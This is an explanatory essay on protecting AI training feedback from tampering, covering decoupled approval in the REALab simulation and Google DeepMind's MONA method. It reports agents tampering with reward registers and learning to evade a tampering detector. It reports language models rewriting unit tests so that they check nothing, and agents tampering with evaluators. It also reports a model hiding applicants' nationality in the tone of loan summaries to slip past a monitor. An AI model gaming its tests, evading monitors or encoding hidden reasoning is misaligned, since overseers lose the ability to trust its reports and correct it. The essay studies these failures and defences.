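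The supervisor's predictions also have to account for the agent's current abilities. A narrow mountain road may be the best route for an expert driver but a terrible one for a learner. Ideally, then, approval would reflect what the current policy will do next, and would change as the policy improves. Uesato and colleagues note that people may find it unnatural to give feedback this way. In their experiments in the REALab simulation, DA-PG tampered no more often than an agent with protected feedback, but the supervisor was a trained program, so the experiments did not test whether people could give such feedback.

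Decoupled approval does not require supervisors to recognize tampering. In Shah's example, an assistant proposes to rewrite the file that holds its user's satisfaction ratings. The user only needs to see that rewriting the file does not help with the task, not that it would corrupt the assistant's training. By contrast, a method that detects and penalizes tampering encourages the agent to find forms of tampering that the detector misses.

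But if supervisors overrate an action when the feedback channel is working perfectly, decoupled approval reinforces that action just as standard training would. In Uesato and colleagues' proof, the method preserves the supervisor's ranking of actions, including any mistakes in it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) likewise find that an agent trained with MONA, a later method that also rewards single steps by approval, keeps an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval.

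Decoupling could only partly protect a chatbot's training signal, because a supervisor has to read a reply to rate it, even if the model did not send it. A reply that flatters the reader or hides an error can therefore get a higher rating without reaching the user. Decoupling would remove the benefit of a command that adds the same bonus to every entry in the ratings log, but training would still reward persuasive wrong answers.

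## Decoupled approval tested in the REALab simulation

The proof behind decoupled approval assumes uniform corruption and doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn the best policy. Uesato and colleagues therefore tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where an agent can move the objects that store its feedback.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

REALab has no protected channel for rewards. The program that supplies feedback writes each value to a *register*, usually a pair of blocks that Kumar and colleagues call the base block and the offset block. It stores a value by placing the offset block relative to the base block's original position, and the agent reads the value from the distance between the two blocks.

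Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the program stores a 2 by placing the offset block at position 2. If the agent pushes the offset block, it falsifies only one reading, because the program repositions that block at the next step. If it pushes the base block back to −15, the program still places the offset block at 2, so the agent reads 17, and every later reading is also 15 too high.

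Kumar and colleagues intend the registers to represent people as well as machines, so a displaced base block can stand for a lasting change in a user's preferences. The analogy is loose because a displaced block, unlike a growing taste for flattery, raises all ratings equally.

In the main task, the agent has limited time to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

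No person rated the agent's actions. Uesato and colleagues first trained a network with secure access to the true rewards, so that it could estimate the total reward Q(s, k) that would follow from action k in state s. The approval of an action was its estimate minus the average over all available actions:

δ(s, k) = Q(s, k) − average of Q(s, ·)

This network ignored tampering, so it did not mark an action down for moving a register.

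The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored value and the value the agent read ever differed by more than 10. This measure can't distinguish deliberate tampering from clumsiness. Kumar and colleagues know of no principled way to do so and recommend comparing each agent with a baseline. The baseline agent here received its rewards securely and had nothing to gain from disturbing the registers, but it still did so in 6% of episodes.

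| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards (baseline) | 6% | 14.8 |

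### What myopic approval achieves and what decoupling adds

The standard agent went straight to the registers, carried them around and ignored the apples. Agents trained on approval without decoupling gathered apples. Their training was myopic, so they gained nothing by walking towards a register, but they picked up any register they passed because that raised the current rating.

Switching from standard training to myopic approval reduced tampering more than decoupling did. With Q-learning, the switch cut tampering by 52 percentage points, and decoupling cut it by another 14. With policy gradients, the reductions were 60 and 12 points, which together brought tampering down to the baseline.

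However, besides changing the time horizon, the first step gave the agent ratings from a network that had already learned the task, and in the policy-gradient case it also changed the learning algorithm. The experiment therefore can't show how much myopia would achieve alone. The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate because the paired agents differed only in whether the rated action was the one they had carried out.

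Decoupling mattered less in a second task, in which agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones. For this task, the researchers trained the approval network to avoid tampering. Agents tampered in 68% of episodes with standard training, 1% with approval but no decoupling, and 1% or 3% with decoupled approval. Decoupling can prevent little tampering when the approval signal already steers agents away from the registers.

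Decoupling mattered far more in 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds where the corruption was uniform, as the proof requires, and larger than the true rewards. Policy gradients reached at least 80% of the approver's return in every world with decoupling, but in 35% of worlds without it.

These results fit Uesato and colleagues' view that myopia is enough when opportunities to tamper are far from the path the best policy takes. That condition is harder to meet when a single action can do a lot. An apple-gathering agent needs many small movements to reach a register, but an assistant that can run a script as a single action could alter a file in one step.

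### A detector that stopped working under training

A more obvious remedy is to penalize tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering from labeled examples, subtracted a penalty based on the estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode when that probability passed 50%. When tested on a standard agent that wasn't used to train it, the network detected every episode with tampering.

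The detector failed once an agent trained against it. The agent learned to alter the registers gradually, which looked unlike the examples, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cutoff. The overall tampering rate of 84% doesn't establish that the detector increased tampering, since results for standard agents varied by about 20 points between runs.

The same detector did help the agent with secure rewards, reducing its accidental tampering from 6% to 2%. That agent had no incentive to get around the penalty. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest combining detection with a method such as decoupling. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, although this check fails if the system learned to evade the detector during training.

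### Limits of the experiment

Each result in the table averages two training runs, measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 points between runs for all but the standard agents, so the reductions from decoupling are unlikely to be noise. The 0.3-point gain in return with policy gradients could be noise, since returns varied by up to 1 point. Two runs are also too few to learn much about rare failures, and a small amount of rewarded tampering could be hidden within the 6% that happens by accident.

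Training took roughly 100 million steps. A person rating one action per second would need more than three years without a break to rate that many. Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based systems that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but in those systems people rated what they had just watched the agent do, which may be faster than rating actions that never happen.

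The simulated supervisor was also unusually reliable. It calculated the value of an action from the true state of the task, and no wording could change its calculation. However, Uesato and colleagues say that the assumption of uniform corruption does not hold in REALab, so the low tampering rates suggest that decoupling can help even where the proof does not apply.

### Two replies to one prompt

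In a chatbot version of decoupling, the model would independently sample two replies to each prompt. The user would receive one, and a rater who had not seen that reply would score the other. Training would change only the probability of the rated reply.

For a model that only writes text, ordinary training with paid raters already comes close to decoupled approval. Raters usually score replies that no user has received, so a reply can influence only its rater. Sampling a separate reply for rating would add almost nothing. Decoupling matters when a reply takes effect before anyone rates it, as when users rate the advice they receive or an assistant runs commands.

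Suppose the shop owner's assistant can run commands. Decoupling keeps training from reinforcing a command for adding the same bonus to every entry in the ratings log, but it can still reinforce a self-aggrandizing command, which raises only the scores of replies that contain it. The developer must also make sure that nothing in the rated reply runs, because a command in it could change the reply's score.

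The owner may still become fonder of praise, but his opinion no longer enters training. The model also can't benefit from finding the small minority of users who reward harmful advice, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Both benefits come from replacing the user with a separate rater, not from drawing a second reply. In a longer conversation, the separation is incomplete because the rater needs to read the earlier turns, including what the model told the owner, to judge the next reply. Flattery in those turns could shift the rater's standards before the rating.

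Decoupled approval also removes one form of selection, in which the model improves its average rating by driving away dissatisfied users. If the owner leaves before a rating form appears, the rater can still score the unsent reply. But if the software discards rated replies that are malformed, the model can again avoid a bad score by producing a malformed reply, as Composer did with its broken tool calls.

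Raters can still make errors, because they read the reply they are scoring and can be flattered or misled by it. A rater may care less about praise for someone else's plan than the plan's owner would, but can still mistake confidence for knowledge.

Decoupling also rules out feedback based on what happens after a reply is sent. Cursor can record whether a developer keeps an edit only if the developer receives it. A rater who scores an unsent edit must predict whether it would have worked, or test it in a separate copy of the project.

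### No direct test on language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of decoupled approval on a language model. Africa and Ting use "decoupling" differently, to mean that a model grades itself but the grade doesn't determine its reward. They caution that a model aware of its situation might still inflate its grades, for instance to influence whether developers deploy it. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) places language models in a setting with corrupted rewards, but asks them to diagnose the corruption from a verified record.

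The closest experiment is a variant that Farquhar and colleagues call "conceptually related to decoupled approval". They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on the first step of a two-step loan task. A frozen model then finished the task, and the score of the outcome served as the approval for the first step. The trained model learned to pass forbidden information to the frozen one, and reward hacking returned. This does not test Uesato and colleagues' method, because the model was still rated on the action it took, and the approval came from outcomes instead of a supervisor's judgment. It does show that a model can still influence its score through an evaluator it does not control.

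### Language models that rewrite their tests

REALab's agents were small networks in an artificial world, but language models now also corrupt their feedback during training. In 2024, Denison and colleagues showed that language models could edit files that appeared to define their reward, although Hahm and colleagues point out that training did not use those files. In newer experiments, the edited code does determine the reward.

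Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though nobody told them to. Overwriting it replaces the verdict that the original function would have given, so this is record corruption. If the edit also affected how later attempts were graded, it would be evaluator change as well.

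From the first few steps, both models tried to rewrite the tests. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote new tests that their own programs could not pass. After about ten steps they tried to solve the problems instead, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests checked nothing.

| Model | Write access in training | Rewrites tests when able to | Problems solved when unable to |
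|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The comparison shows that training with access to the tests made the models habitually tamper with them instead of solving problems honestly. The models seem to have returned to tampering because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests, although Llama did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count in each update, both models returned to tampering sooner.

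Two newer Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, rewrote their tests in 79.0% and 75.2% of cases after the same training. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026), eight models could either solve arithmetic puzzles or alter the files that defined and checked them, but only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers fine-tuned the others on another model's solutions before reinforcement learning, several also learned to cheat, although only 1.2% of those solutions cheated. One eventually cheated in 96% of its answers.

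Wu and Tang granted write access deliberately and don't present it as typical of production systems. They observe that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their own remedy, which penalizes internal signs of shortcut-taking. Restricting permissions is also simpler than decoupling, which would need protected tests anyway. The grading software has to run a program to score it, and a program that can overwrite its tests can raise its own score even if no user ever receives it. Protecting the tests prevents this tampering without decoupling.

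Evidence from finished agents supports locking the grader. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of their episodes, succeeding in 50% of episodes when they could modify it and in none when it was locked. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, grades work using its own clean copy of the source and checking code, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. A few agents still gained points by exploiting gaps in what the tests covered. Fixing this kind of evaluator error requires better tests rather than stronger locks.

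## MONA, which rewards single steps by an overseer's approval

In REALab, switching to myopic approval reduced tampering more than decoupling did. A later method from Google DeepMind, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains language models with a short horizon but without decoupling. For each step, the agent receives that step's own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only where the overseer can see why the plan is useful.

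Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to address *multi-step reward hacking*, a kind of feedback gaming that takes at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient alone. For example, an agent might first weaken a check and then pass it.

### The credit that disappears

Suppose an agent takes action a_i in state s_i, and the episode ends at step T. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action to maximize

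r(s_i, a_i) + average of Σ_{j=i+1}^{T} γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j)

where γ is the weight on later rewards. MONA replaces the sum with the overseer's approval:

r_now(s_i, a_i) + r_approval(s_i, a_i)

The overseer has to judge how good the action looks for the future without checking what it led to.

In the causal diagram for ordinary training, a path runs from the action through later states to later rewards:

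a_i → s_{i+1} → r_{i+1}

Under MONA, the action still affects those states, but later rewards no longer count towards the action's score. By the criterion in *Agent Incentives*, the agent then has no incentive to control the states. It still has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, for instance by making a bad step look promising.

### A weak check in two steps

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer grades the tests from 0 to 1, and the reward for the program is the share of those tests it passes. The numbers are invented.

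| Step one | Overseer's grade for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit to step one, ordinary training | Credit to step one, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| One easy test, repeated | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training favors the easy test by 0.1, even though the overseer disliked it, because that test makes the second step easier. MONA favors the thorough tests by 0.3. It still trains the second step to pass whatever tests it is given, so a program that exploits an easy test gets full reward, but none of that reward goes to the first step.

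MONA can help even if the overseer doesn't notice the weakness. If both sets of tests received a grade of 0.7, ordinary training would favor the easy set by 1.7 to 1.3, while MONA would favor neither. But if the overseer graded the easy set higher, perhaps because it contained fewer mistakes, MONA would reinforce it.

The same reasoning applies to changes in people. In the earlier action-advice example, training favored encouragement over a warning only because the first reply shared the credit for the happier user's second rating, and MONA would remove that credit.

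### Why decoupling is a different remedy

Decoupling changes which action the supervisor rates, but not the time horizon. Uesato and colleagues combined it with myopic training, which solves a separate problem. With decoupling and a long horizon, an agent could still earn credit for an early step that makes later ratings easier to raise. MONA removes that credit, but it rates the action the agent has just carried out, so it reinforces a command that immediately adds 4 points to its own entry in the ratings log. Decoupling would cancel that bonus on average, provided the command raised every entry equally.

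MONA changes almost nothing for a chatbot that gives one reply and receives one rating. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, describes RLHF as already myopic optimization of human approval. MONA matters for agents that work through many steps, where developers would otherwise pass the final reward back to every step.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA on three tasks. In the two language-model tasks, the methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the second step's reward also trained the first, so the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon. The percentages for the third task, a gridworld, come from a version with neural-network policies.

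| Task | Observed reward, ordinary training | Observed reward, MONA | True performance, ordinary training | True performance, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests and code | Higher | Lower | Worse on hidden tests | Better on hidden tests |
| Loan decisions | Near the maximum of 1 | About 0.4 | Decisions depend on nationality | Decisions don't depend on nationality |
| Gridworld with a camera | Up to 2 per episode | Up to 1 per episode | Intended behavior in 7.7% of episodes | Intended behavior in 99.9% of episodes |

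**Writing tests and code.** This task models delegated oversight, in which developers rely on an agent to help specify how they will grade it. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This grade had a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing the tests, so ordinary training strongly favored passing them even if the grade fell.

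After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA model's program called Python's sorting function. A small penalty on long programs probably strengthened the cheating, since returning the input takes fewer characters than sorting it.

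The MONA model's grade didn't reward coverage, so its broader tests may reflect habits it had before this training. Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer. This left room for improvement but may have changed what it tried.

**Loan decisions.** The second task models encoded reasoning. The model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right label every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

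0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinarily trained model scored well above this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favorably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the applicant had "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities in this way sharply reduced the ordinarily trained model's score but had little effect on the MONA model's.

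The monitor did not cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the results barely changed. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so it found the concealed method first. By contrast, in the Google training run that Dragan and Popa describe, an accidental penalty on the model's reasoning reduced how often it mentioned its shortcuts.

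Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, found similar concealment without any monitor. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American one. Its decisions followed nationality about 99.5% of the time, but it never gave nationality as a reason. When they swapped the nationality in the application and kept the model's written reasoning, about 85% of decisions stayed the same, so most of the bias passed through the reasoning. Because the model reasoned and decided in a single reply, MONA would not help unless a developer split the reply into separate steps and stopped the decision's reward from training the reasoning.

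The third task models sensor tampering. In a grid of 16 squares, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view. The designers count the second box as −1, so the true reward for doing this is 0 before the move penalty.

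In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked this result against training data the original team released. The ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and the MONA agent in none. This confirms the published contrast but does not independently repeat the full training runs.

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop. This matters, since training can look safe only because the starting model never tries to cheat. Both methods produced honest models for that reason in early versions of the programming task.

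### How good the approval must be

In the gridworld, the researchers took approval from a policy that solved the task as intended, then added random noise. The fully myopic agent behaved as intended less consistently as the noise increased. Extending its horizon, so that it counted actual rewards over several future steps, restored some of its ability, but a long enough horizon brought the cheating back. Even with heavy noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating. Longer horizons stayed safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. In practice, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest harmful plan needs.

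Agents that received no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they cheated less than agents that received very noisy approval.

Approval must also not depend on what happens after the step. In the loan task, cheating returned when a frozen model's results served as the approval. Farquhar and colleagues rank possible sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. An overseer who predicts whether a step will help, without seeing how the agent continues, is among the safest. A prediction market is riskier because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet that the summary will lead to a high score. The overseer would then approve a trick that only the traders had understood. Approval depends most on outcomes when the overseer lets the whole episode play out and passes back the final reward, which is the same as ordinary training.

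Heath tried to learn the approval signal from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended behavior, another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating, and approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best reported run, the agent never cheated but did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most of Heath's settings were run only once. An agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about safety. The second classifier also needs labeled examples of cheating, which a developer won't have for tricks that nobody can detect.

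### Gaming within one step

MONA does not prevent a single answer from fooling the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, since one flattering reply can earn a high rating. They also report a one-step trick in their own programming task, where the model sometimes wrote a long series of if-else statements with the expected output for each test. A penalty on long programs removed the advantage of doing this, but it was an ordinary patch for a fault they could see.

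The MONA paper argues that single steps are easier to evaluate than long plans and can do less damage. Both advantages depend on the size of the step, so a developer should keep steps small enough that no single one can cause unacceptable harm.

Fixing single-step errors can also conflict with MONA. Liang and colleagues proposed reducing sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of what happens after a user takes the model's advice. A rater who sees the shop owner's business fail might stop rewarding flattery. But the rating then depends on outcomes, which can restore the model's incentive to use an early step to manipulate later ones. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep ratings based on the overseer's foresight and improve the overseer by other means, such as AI assistance.

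Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee that the behavior disappears. A harmful plan may happen to look good to the overseer at every step, or the agent may have acquired long-term goals that its training did not directly reward. Steven Byrnes argues for the second possibility in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, an essay on the same training idea that he updated in 2025 to mention MONA. An agent needs expectations about the future to predict what an overseer will approve, and he thinks it will probably come to care about some of those outcomes. Single-step training reinforces such goals as long as they help the agent win approval. Byrnes accepts that the method solves the narrower problem of rewarding harmful multi-step plans. None of the three experiments tests his objection, because they measure what the training rewards, not what goals an agent brings to new situations.

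### Good plans that the overseer misses

An overseer can't approve a step for reasons that nobody can explain to them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. A model trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so the surprising move was good. Where the reward is unreliable, a surprising plan may instead exploit an error in the reward. MONA keeps a model from learning such exploits, but also from learning good plans that the overseer can't understand.

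It doesn't limit an agent to copying its overseer, however. Suppose approval equals the total reward V that an expert would go on to earn from the next state s′. MONA then picks the action with the highest

r(s, a) + V(s′)

The agent can always choose the expert's action, so its choice is at least as good as the expert's at every step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, assuming perfect optimization, the agent's policy earns at least as much total reward as the expert's. This guarantee applies to the specified reward, so its usefulness depends on how well that reward is specified.

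Byrnes doubts that real overseers could supply such approval. In his example, an AI system designing an airplane proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature at which its factory tempers steel. To know whether this is worth doing, the overseer would need to understand most of the project so far. The overseer must also pick out the useful proposal from perhaps a million that look similar, because the agent isn't rewarded for real progress that the overseer can't recognize. Byrnes concludes that MONA would make AI systems much less capable, though he says there may be good answers to his complaints.

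Rohin Shah, who also worked on MONA, gives a partial answer in the discussion below the researchers' post. If an overseer wrongly approves clicking "Menu" when an assistant is trying to book a table, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. The agent would be inefficient but not useless. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which would prevent many simple mistakes. This answer works for tasks where errors soon become visible, but errors with the airplane's bolts do not.

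The experiments don't show how much performance MONA gives up in general, because the researchers chose tasks in which models would learn to cheat under ordinary training. MONA's better true performance in the programming task shows that it can beat ordinary training when the reward is badly flawed, but it might do worse when the reward is mostly sound. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for them. When a reader asked for tests on tasks not selected for cheating, the researchers said they would like to see such tests, but the core team had moved on to other work.
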